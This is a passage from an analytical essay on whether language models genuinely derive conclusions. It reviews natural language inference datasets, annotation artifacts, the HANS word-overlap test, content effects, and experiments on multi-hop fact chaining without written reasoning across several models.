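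The third requirement excludes the creature that is wired to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, and chains that work for a single question. A mechanism can meet this requirement to different degrees, depending on how many other contents it handles. One that combines ages with elements but not with presidents is narrower than any rule a logician would write down, but much more general than a lookup table. Failures are also hard to interpret. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a system may have a built-in rule but rarely follow it because something keeps interfering. A defender could explain away almost any failure like this, so the claim of interference needs independent evidence, such as evidence that the model retrieves 86 too late for any remaining layer to use it.

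A derivation can meet all three requirements and still reach a false conclusion. A model that believes Tesla died at 87 and answers "francium" can meet them, and so can a model whose mechanism always adds one to the age before looking up the element. But it would be odd to credit the second model with having derived a *logical consequence* of its premises. For that, the mechanism must also lead from true premises only to true conclusions.

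The three requirements also leave out taking, the condition that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian could object that without it they describe a mere causal process, for which nobody would hold a model responsible. That may be so, but whether a model worked out an answer is a different question from whether it deserves praise or blame for doing so. The requirements also have the advantage that researchers can test them with probes and interventions.

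### The view that models only appear to reason

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models generate text from learned associations, and that this text looks like reasoning because the models learned from text containing so much human reasoning. They focus mainly on abduction, inference to a hypothesis that would explain the evidence. If a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil and then settle on the battery. A mechanic would reach that answer by thinking about cars, but they say the model strings together probable sentences about car trouble. They describe the model as having a "stochastic core", a random process guided by probabilities, and only the appearance of abduction.

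They support this with cases in which some models solve a puzzle in one form but fail when the wording changes slightly, or accept fallacies unless someone prompts them to be critical. Failures of the first kind do count against the third requirement, because they suggest that the earlier success came from something narrower than a general mechanism. But several of these results concern older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), and they show only that particular successes were not derivations, which leaves open whether others could be.

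The best reply is that "stochastic" describes a model's output and leaves open how the model computes the probabilities. Floridi and colleagues say that a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because that is the most common continuation in its training text. That can't explain the answer to a question whose two parts have never appeared together in any text. If a model gives "radon" a high probability as the answer to such a question, it must have computed that from other things it learned. It may have done so by loose association, by guessing, or by first arriving at 86, and any of these would produce a probability.

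They themselves remark that whether a process counts as random can depend on how one describes it. If Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to anyone who doesn't see the coin, but given the toss, they are not random. Similarly, one can run a model so that it always produces its most probable token, which involves no randomness. Even when the program draws a token at random, it does so after any derivation in that pass has taken place.

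Floridi and colleagues also grant that larger models are better at questions that combine two facts, and that models can "recombine known pieces in novel ways". They prefer to call this statistical inference, which often gives sensible conclusions but does not guarantee correct ones. Human inference does not guarantee correct conclusions either, and if a recombination met the three requirements, calling it statistical does not seem to be a reason to deny that the model derived the conclusion.

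Their other points are that a model has no contact with the world, cannot check for itself what is true, and does not understand what it writes. These points bear more on whether a model knows that Tesla died at 86, or understands what dying is, than on whether it has derived a conclusion. Someone who had read in an unreliable quiz book that Tesla died at 86 and that radon has atomic number 86 could still conclude that radon is the element whose atomic number matches Tesla's age at death, even without knowing what an atomic number is.

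## What tests with the premises in the prompt show

The simplest way to make sure a model has the premises for a derivation is to put them in the prompt. Computer scientists have done this for about twenty years in a task called natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to classify the pair as entailment if the premise entails the hypothesis, contradiction if it contradicts it, or neutral if it does neither.

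### What the labels record

The two best-known collections of such pairs are SNLI, which researchers at Stanford built from photo captions, and the more varied MultiNLI. For both, online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reproduce the example from the SNLI workers' instructions. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", and the hypotheses are:

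- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The first label is nearly right even by strict standards. Dogs are animals by definition, and the only gap is that a field can be indoors. The third label doesn't meet those standards, because two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch. The two sentences conflict only if they describe the same animals in the same photo, which the workers assumed.

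The labels therefore record what a sensible reader would conclude, which often does not strictly follow from the premises. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between common-sense and logical entailment. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the common-sense kind "entailment by democracy" and considers it reasonable for studying how people use language, but not a basis for judging whether an inference is correct. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) says that the logical properties of the NLI task are often mischaracterized.

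Readers also disagree about the labels. A later project collected 100 human labels for each of several thousand pairs, and *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used them to examine 40 MultiNLI pairs on which Llama 3.1 405B's answer had been marked wrong. All 40 left some room for interpretation. In one case 31 of the 100 people agreed with the model, and in another most of them chose the model's label. A score of 90% on such a test may therefore be about as high as is meaningful. Mathematical text leaves less room for interpretation, but *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that experts can disagree even there, and that models still had room to improve.

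### Right answers without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not have derived anything from the premises. It still labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

The workers' habits made this possible. To write an entailed sentence quickly, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a reason. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

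Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into those the classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. One of the best models of the time scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second, so the clues had inflated its score. But a model using only the clues would have scored far below 73% on the second group, where the clues point the wrong way, so this model must have made some use of the premises.

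Large language models have mostly not learned the task from these collections, so they have less opportunity to pick up the workers' habits, but they have writing habits of their own. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had language models write the hypotheses and trained premise-free classifiers on them. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar clues. It is therefore worth running a premise-free classifier on a model-written test before using it.

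### Word overlap

A system can also use the words of a premise without using their meaning. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. This rule usually works in the MultiNLI training data, where 2,158 pairs with complete overlap support it and 261 go against it.

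Their test, HANS, has 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs, half of which break the rule. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. In other pairs that break the rule, the second sentence is a continuous piece of the first ("The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced") or a complete clause from it ("If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept").

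McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, which was then among the best. The models got nearly every entailed pair right, but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs where the subject and object had changed places. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for a retrained BERT, which scored 85% on MultiNLI and about 10% on the non-entailed pairs that test word overlap.

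BERT's answers depended on the premise, since they would have changed if its words had been different, but they mostly did not depend on who visited whom. If a derived answer must depend on a premise because of the premise's content, then even BERT's correct answers on these pairs were not derivations.

The training data was largely at fault. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, most models did very well on the test. The improvement partly carried over to kinds of sentence they had left out of the added data. BERT learned to take account of adverbs such as "probably", but when all the added pairs with passive premises were non-entailed, it also learned to classify every pair with a passive premise as non-entailed.

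People do not seem to rely on the overlap rule. Online workers got 76% of a sample of HANS right and did about equally well whether or not the answer was "entailment", while three linguists averaged 97%.

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, report that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, scored 76% on HANS with no examples in the prompt and 80% with three. To make the test harder, they combined up to five cues that favour "entailment" in one pair: high word overlap, similar meaning, a shorter hypothesis, a word like "might", and a man in a typically male job. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, where guessing would give 33%.

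| Model | Three cues, immediate answer | Three cues, written reasoning | Five cues, immediate answer | Five cues, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71 | 88 | 56 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 82 | 55 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82 | 82 | 61 | 63 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that simple cues still mislead even the best models. I doubt that the five-cue results show this. In one entailed pair, the premise introduces Morgan, a plumber, and continues "He builds furniture", while the hypothesis begins "He might build furniture". The neutral pairs use the same kinds of phrases but leave "he" out of the premise, and they count as neutral because the person named could be a woman. But a reader will naturally take "he" in the hypothesis to mean the only person mentioned, and on that reading the answer is "entailment". A third of the pairs are neutral, so a model that read them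 all this way and made no other mistake would score 67%. This reading would also explain why written reasoning hardly helps, since more reasoning does not settle whom "he" refers to.

Some of the pairs labeled as contradictions are doubtful too. In one, a trader named Avery says he will organize holiday meals only if 30 boxes of food arrive in time, and only 11 arrive. The hypothesis is that he perhaps organized the meals after delivering 30 boxes. This is unlikely but possible, since Avery may have delivered his boxes somewhere else. Someone applying strict logic would therefore label the pair neutral and be marked wrong.

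### Familiar and believable conclusions

Large models pose a different problem, because they may already classify the hypothesis as true or false without the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied this in GPT-3.5, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, all now several generations old. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

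After this change, a manual check found that only about 10% of the new pairs were entailments, so most answers of "entailment" were mistakes. The models were about twice as likely to make this mistake when they had previously called the hypothesis true (1.9 times as likely for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

Familiarity pointed to the correct label on some of the unchanged pairs and to the wrong one on others. McKenna and colleagues scored these two groups separately, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 got 85 on the first group and 11 on the second. In another test, they replaced the names with those of other well-known things, which doesn't affect the logic. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same inference holds for Helsinki and apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the entailments before the swap but only 55% after it.

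*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this with the success of classifiers that are not given the premise. Both answer from the hypothesis alone, but the classifiers learned their clues from the test collection, while the large models learned their facts in pretraining. Removing clues from the collection would therefore not stop the large models from relying on facts they already know.

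These models may have been unable to distinguish between what followed from the premise and what they believed, or they may have answered a different question. The pairs come from a collection that phrases its questions as "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?", and someone who knows that Bush is a Texas politician might well say yes. But the prompts contained four worked examples with explanations, and telling the models to ignore what they knew changed little, so a misunderstanding can explain only part of the result.

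People have a similar weakness. Consider the argument that all flowers need water, that roses need water, and that roses are therefore flowers. It is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers, but many people accept it because the conclusion is true. Psychologists call this a content effect. Dasgupta and colleagues reported similar effects in language models in 2022 and compared them to the human ones. Content effects are not usually taken to show that people never reason, but they do make accepting a believable conclusion weak evidence of having derived it, for people as well as models.

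*DERELAB* (2026) found a related bias in reasoning where new information can weaken a conclusion. For example, one might conclude that a bird can fly and then learn that it has a broken wing. Models tended to stick to the original conclusion, and this bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly said that the new information weakened the conclusion but still said, in the same reply, that the conclusion followed. They had apparently registered what the new premise meant without using it in their answer.

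### Deductions of several steps

Invented words get rid of familiarity. Suppose a prompt contains these sentences:

- Every florp is a mib.
- Every mib is a tozz.
- No tozz is blue.
- Sam is a florp.

The premises in the prompt imply in three steps that Sam is not blue. The model could not have learned this from its training text, and an experimenter can make the proof as long as they like by adding more kinds of creature. But the prompt should include rules that the proof doesn't use, such as "Every grell is blue". Otherwise a model could answer correctly just by detecting that "no" and "blue" occur in the same sentence.

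Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, used problems with ordinary words but neutral content. The problems, which psychologists had earlier given to people, are about coloured marbles in a box. One has three premises: there is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive one; if there is an olive marble, there is a brown one; and there is either a brown marble or a black one, but not both. The question is whether it follows that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both.

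LLaMA-2-70B answered that the conclusion follows, reasoning that a pink marble requires an olive one, an olive one requires a brown one, and a brown one rules out a black one. Each step is correct, but the reasoning doesn't cover a box without a pink marble. A box with only a brown marble fits all three premises and has neither a pink marble nor a black one, so the conclusion does not follow.

Mondorf and Plank gave five small or medium-sized open models 12 such problems five times each, and two annotators checked the written reasoning line by line. Mistral-7B gave the right answer 55% of the time but reasoned soundly only 25% of the time. LLaMA-2-7B was right 47% of the time and never reasoned soundly. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and luck is enough to explain most of the right answers.

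The models used some of the same strategies as people, such as assuming that a certain marble is in the box and seeing what follows. They never drew a diagram of all the possibilities, which was people's favourite method. But Mondorf and Plank point out that the people had pencil and paper.

The best models should no longer have much trouble with problems that have three or four premises. Judging by its results on competition mathematics without writing out steps, GPT-6 Astra can handle longer deductions.

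Greenblatt's experiment with lookup tables is close to a test with controlled depth. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right, all without written steps. It did far worse when it had to chain facts from its weights. Repetition probably helps because each token can draw only on earlier ones, so when a table comes before the question, the model first processes it without information about which entry it will need.

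This is good evidence that a model can combine premises in a single pass. The prompt supplies the premises, and the model handles many different entries equally well, as a general mechanism would. But matching entries is a very simple step, and the tables contained true facts, such as the winners of Nobel Prizes. Repeating the experiment with false tables, for example with two winners swapped, would show whether facts learned in training contributed to the answers. A model that was using the table would give the swapped answers.

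### Entailment in the probabilities of sentences

All these tests require a model to give a verdict. But a model might also be sensitive to entailment when it is only continuing a text. People who have said "I have two cats" rarely go on to say "I don't have a cat", because they would be contradicting themselves. They rarely add "I have a cat" either, because the listener already knows that. A model that predicts text well has to give both continuations a low probability.

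Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this into a theorem. In the simplest version, every speaker picks sentences at random from those they believe to be true. Let P(*x y*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. Then *x* entails *y* exactly when

P(*x y*) = P(*x x*).

If *x* entails *y*, every speaker who believes *x* also believes *y*, and after saying *x* is as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*. If *x* does not entail *y*, some speakers believe *x* but not *y*. They may repeat *x* but will never add *y*, so P(*x y*) is smaller than P(*x x*).

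Real speakers try to be informative and brief. For speakers who always do, the condition becomes

log P(*x y*) − log P(*x* end) = log P(*y y*) − log P(*y* end),

where "end" means that the text stops. The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with saying nothing more, and the right side compares repeating *y* with saying nothing more. When *x* entails *y*, adding *y* is as pointless as saying *y* twice, and the two sides are equal. When *y* would tell the listener something new, the left side should be larger. (One exception is that the two sides can also be equal if *y* nearly contradicts *x*.)

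Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using ordinary test collections including MultiNLI. The difference between the two sides distinguished entailed pairs from others clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better also tended to do better on this test. But the difference was larger for entailed pairs, the opposite of what the theory predicts, because the models assigned entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory allows.

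The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In samples from six kinds of text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. If speakers avoided redundancy, the figure would be below 0.005%. Some of these sentences repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up or drew a conclusion. One restaurant reviewer complained at length about watery, tasteless oysters and then added, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." Merrill and colleagues suggest that such conclusions could explain the reversed sign, but they cannot yet say why sentences with "and" and "or" fitted the original theory better.

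This shows that next-word prediction can make a model sensitive to something closely related to entailment, though it may not be entailment in the strict sense. A reader of the oyster review expects the reviewer to be disappointed, whether or not the complaints strictly imply it. The formula also doesn't show that the model can use this information when someone asks what follows. The researchers supplied the formula and needed labelled pairs to discover which way round it works.

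### Recognising that a conclusion follows

A model that correctly outputs "entailment" need not believe the hypothesis, just as a model that answers "gold" on the supposition that Tesla died at 79 need not believe that gold is the right element. The label expresses at most the belief that if the premises are true, so is the hypothesis. Carroll's tortoise accepted a conditional of this kind, along with both premises, and still did not accept the conclusion.

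The task also supplies the conclusion along with the premise it follows from. The teacher with 112 pupils would surely have answered "contradiction" if shown that number and the claim that the pupils could form equal teams of three, but it didn't occur to her to put the two together. Likewise, a model that labels every pair correctly may still fail to draw the same conclusions when it has to find the relevant premises itself.

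A wrong label can also result from a correct inference based on a different reading of the sentences. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013) described this problem before the large collections existed, and listed ambiguous words and unclear pronouns among the causes. It used a small artificial vocabulary in which every sentence has one meaning and one grammatical structure. A mistake in such a language is much better evidence of a faulty inference. With ordinary sentences, the experimenter can at least ask the model whom a pronoun refers to.

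## Telling a worked-out answer from a remembered one

A tester knows that the model has the premises when they are in the prompt, but has to check when the model must recall them. A two-hop test therefore starts with the single questions, such as how old Tesla was when he died and which element has atomic number 86. The model then has to answer the combined question immediately, without written reasoning. Some testers also let it write out the steps, because a model that fails even then may have misunderstood the question. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single questions right, and 96.8% of the combined ones when it could reason in writing.

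### What a score means

A model can't chain facts it doesn't have, so its score on the combined questions needs a correction for missing facts. Suppose a model has the first fact for 90% of the questions and the second for 90%, and that having one doesn't affect the chance of having the other. It then has both facts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, which is the score that perfect chaining would give. A score of 60% is about 74% of that maximum.

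Assuming independence makes little difference here. Without that assumption, the model could know both facts for anywhere from 80% of the questions (if its gaps never coincide) to 90% (if they always do), which puts the result between 67% and 75%. But if it knew each fact only half the time, it could know both for anywhere from none to half of the questions, and the two averages would be almost useless. It is safer to keep only the questions for which the model got both single facts right. Press and colleagues (2023) call how often a model knows both facts but fails to combine them the "compositionality gap".

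Even the corrected figure may misstate how often the model chains facts. It may be too low, because a model that believes Tesla died at 87 and answers "francium" has chained correctly but gets no credit. A tester can avoid this by comparing the combined answer with the one implied by the model's own single answers. The figure may also be too high, because some right answers don't come from chaining. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, observe that one cannot tell from an accuracy score whether a correct answer reflects memorised knowledge or reasoning.

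### Three shortcuts and a test without them

In the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A page about the song is likely to mention Ono, so a model could have learned to associate her with the title and answer correctly without using the fact that Lennon performed it.

Another question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so it is a good guess even without her birth year. Johansson is also American, so her name and the answer occur together in many texts.

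Sometimes the bridge entity is easy to guess. If a question asks for the capital of the country where someone called Giuseppe Bianchi was born, his name suggests Italy. A model that answers "Rome" may have combined its knowledge of Italy's capital with a guess based on the name, rather than with a fact about where this man was born.

Yang and colleagues built a test to exclude such cases. They left out every question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text, so a question about Johansson with the answer "United States" would not qualify. They also chose carefully which kinds of fact to include, and removed questions a model might answer correctly by guessing or from only part of the wording. The filter can't be perfect, because outsiders cannot search the training text of most leading models.

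The models still answered many of the remaining questions, but their success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. In cases where they knew both facts, the best models combined them about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. An overall score would have hidden this difference, since it depends mostly on the test's mix of bridge types. One possible reason for the difference is that texts constantly discuss countries and state further facts about them, while a year more often appears as a detail in a sentence about something else. Training may therefore have given a model far more practice at recalling further facts about "France" than about "1984".

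### Invented facts

Researchers who invent the facts don't need to search any training text for the answer. In the main experiment of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on each fact separately, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

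The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could first write the intermediate answer, such as "Hay". When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the correct city was hardly more probable than a random city from another test question.

The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain the failures. A model that stores the fact about Russ in a late layer and the fact about Hay in an early one would retrieve "Hay" too late to use the second fact. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training facts about spouses into the first 12 layers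 and facts about cities into the next 12, but this didn't help. Extra training that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer didn't help either, because the model learned to do so only for the training questions.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, and it could already have known from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about the invented facts and about 65% of those about the real ones. Without writing out steps, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts. It could have known both facts for only about 65% of these questions, so its score was roughly 31% of what was possible.

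That is strong evidence that the model can chain facts together. Nobody had written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen before, so the model could only connect her to Odersky through Scala. The fine-tuning works like an intervention on one premise, because if the researchers had taught the model that she prefers Python, the right answer would have been Guido van Rossum.

Balesni and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that shortcuts are impossible in this experiment. One of their invented facts is that a person named Virtanen was born in Finland, and a model could guess the country because Virtanen is among the most common Finnish surnames. Nothing in the name suggests Scala, though, so such guesses could explain only some of the successes.

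The failure with two invented facts is much harder to interpret. The models had the facts, since they could use them in writing. The experiment with Scala counts against the general claim that models can't chain two separately learned facts in a single pass. Fine-tuning may instead store facts in a form less suited to chaining. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, and as an input when it learns where Hay was born, and that its internal representations of the two don't match. Writing the name down solves this problem because the output then becomes an input. But they don't explain why chaining works when just one of the facts is real. A natural guess is that Scala appeared in both roles very often during pretraining, while Hay did so only in a small set of artificial questions.

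The models also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of chaining, because when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one text, the model can learn to predict the city directly from the person, just as a model could learn to associate Tesla with radon from a trivia page.

### Real facts from unrelated subjects

Greenblatt's test, from January 2026, uses real facts that few texts would bring together. To answer one of the three-hop questions, a model must find the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. A model that always gave the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time, and the intermediate values are about as hard to guess. Greenblatt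 also avoided descriptions so commonly used in place of a name that a model hardly has to retrieve anything to get from one to the other, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning, with filler tokens or repetition of the question where these helped.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |
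| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

GPT-4's score on three hops is no better than guessing, and on four hops every model was at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro knew nearly all the single facts, it lost about 40% of its correct answers going from one hop to two, and 43% of the rest going from two to three. A similar loss at the fourth hop would have left it with around 19% right, more than it actually got. The drop to chance looks more like a limit on depth, as though the model had too few layers for a fourth step, than like one more step that sometimes fails.

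Another of Greenblatt's experiments separates depth from the number of facts. In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can retrieve the two numbers in parallel, but it has to add them before it can look for the element.

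Gemini 3 Pro's 60% depends on the choice of facts. When Greenblatt used only questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, and the easier set left out questions about them. The questions also come from a small number of templates. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's score at a little under 10%. Because the facts are real, nobody can completely rule out that some pairings occurred in training text. But the text would have had to contain an enormous number of odd pairings for a model to get 60% right that way.

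Many of the bridge entities in this test are numbers or years, the type models did worst on in Yang and colleagues' test. The questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 60% on such questions would have been surprising a year or two earlier. Newer models don't always do better, though, as Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

### Longer chains in later models

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. Its questions chain facts from Wikidata, a public database, as in the two-hop question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" It scored each model only on questions whose individual facts the model had all answered correctly, so the scores need no correction for missing facts. The models got between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of those with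 four or more hops.

Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, replaced every name with an invented one and mixed in 16 other chains of the same kind. In this setup, the models answered all of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones correctly. They can evidently follow a chain of three links in the time available, but have difficulty when they must also retrieve each link from their weights.

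To exclude shortcuts, the researchers dropped chains in which Wikidata directly links two items that aren't neighbours in the chain. This is a weaker filter than the one Yang and colleagues used. Texts can mention *Jaws* and its director's year of birth together whether or not a database links them, so some of the correct two-hop answers may still have been remembered rather than worked out.

Among closed models, GPT-6 Astra seems to have gone well beyond this. Subramani wrote 24 new questions for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and asked each question at least 20 times. One asks the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade's name with a description, the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. They then describe the Danube as the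 longest river through Ulm, and Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| The question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| Einstein | 20 | 0 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops where some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The post omits the answers to keep them out of future training sets.

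Subramani calls the study unsystematic, and asking one question 20 times reveals much less than asking 20 different questions. Most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves only about six likely elements, so Sol's 30% could be largely guesswork. All four versions also have the same answer, so a model that happened to favour that element would do well on each of them. But a fixed preference can't explain why Astra's score falls from 100% to 20% as the descriptions get longer, a decline we would expect from a model that works through the chain.

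*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives further evidence for the same conclusion. On a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, Astra made no mistakes, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Lookup tasks needn't involve stored facts, though, and the result may be due more to the kind of matching that models already did well when the facts were in the prompt.

Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from its recurrent depth (a looped design). This would solve the problem of facts stored in the wrong order, because a fact in an early layer becomes available again on the second run. But it may not be the main reason. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it uses the design.

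### What has to be in the training text

In ordinary pretraining, nobody controls which facts appear together in the training text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The training text gave single facts about everyone, but it also included statements combining those facts, such as when Zinedine's closest friend was born, for only one of two groups of people. Each person's friend and enemy were in the same group as that person.

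After further training on combined questions about some people in the first group, the models correctly answered up to 76% of such questions about others in that group. They got only 1% or 2% right for the second group, which is chance level, even though they knew 97% of the single facts in some versions of the experiment. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding combined statements to the training text, none of which helped with the second group. They conclude that exposure to a combined context is necessary for this kind of reasoning, and that the training produced associations with particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts.

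The 76% may reflect memory rather than chaining. The test questions were new to the last stage of training, but the earlier training text contained combined statements about the same people, and some of those may have given the answers. The effect of the text's format fits this explanation. Statements that named the friend, and so spelled out both steps, didn't help on their own. The models improved only when they also saw statements that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did.

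The failure with the second group is more informative, but Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is a counterexample to a simple reading of it. She appeared in Llama 3 8B's training only in single facts, yet the model could still sometimes name the creator of her favourite language, Scala. The bridge entity may explain the difference. Scala is a real language that appears in many contexts, while the friends of people in the second group also appeared only in single facts. Perhaps the first entity in a chain can appear only in single facts as long as the bridge entity appears in many contexts.

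In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on artificial text and then asked two-hop questions whose bridge entity, the middle item linking the two facts, had appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard model and two looped models answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped models, called Baton, that passes the bridge entity to the second loop in the form it would have as an input token. When training rewarded only the final answer, two of the three versions of Baton answered these questions almost perfectly.

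This fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that the first step produces the bridge entity in the wrong form for the second. It also shows that a network can chain facts without practice on each bridge entity. But when Zhang and Chen trained Baton to predict every token, as language models are trained, its accuracy on these questions rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, while the model could still recall both facts. Ordinary training may therefore fail to preserve a general ability to chain facts, even in a network that has acquired it.

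The amount of training also matters. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-2-style models can learn to chain facts from artificial data, but that the data they need grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. For example, if two hops took a million examples and each further hop multiplied that number by ten, five hops would take a billion. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares how models trained on ordinary text answer what it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question, about a person's year of birth. Most of the models stayed near random guessing. Only those with 8 billion weights, after training on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

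All of these models are tiny compared with Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra. Karmim and colleagues argue that size wouldn't change their result, because no number of weights can replace a missing training signal. That is plausible for people who appear only in isolated single facts, but hardly anyone in real text appears only that way. A large model's training text mentions Tesla, and the number 86, in so many contexts that it is unclear what would count as a lack of exposure. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur near each other in long texts could substitute for explicit combined statements.

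### Whether a practised ability is inference

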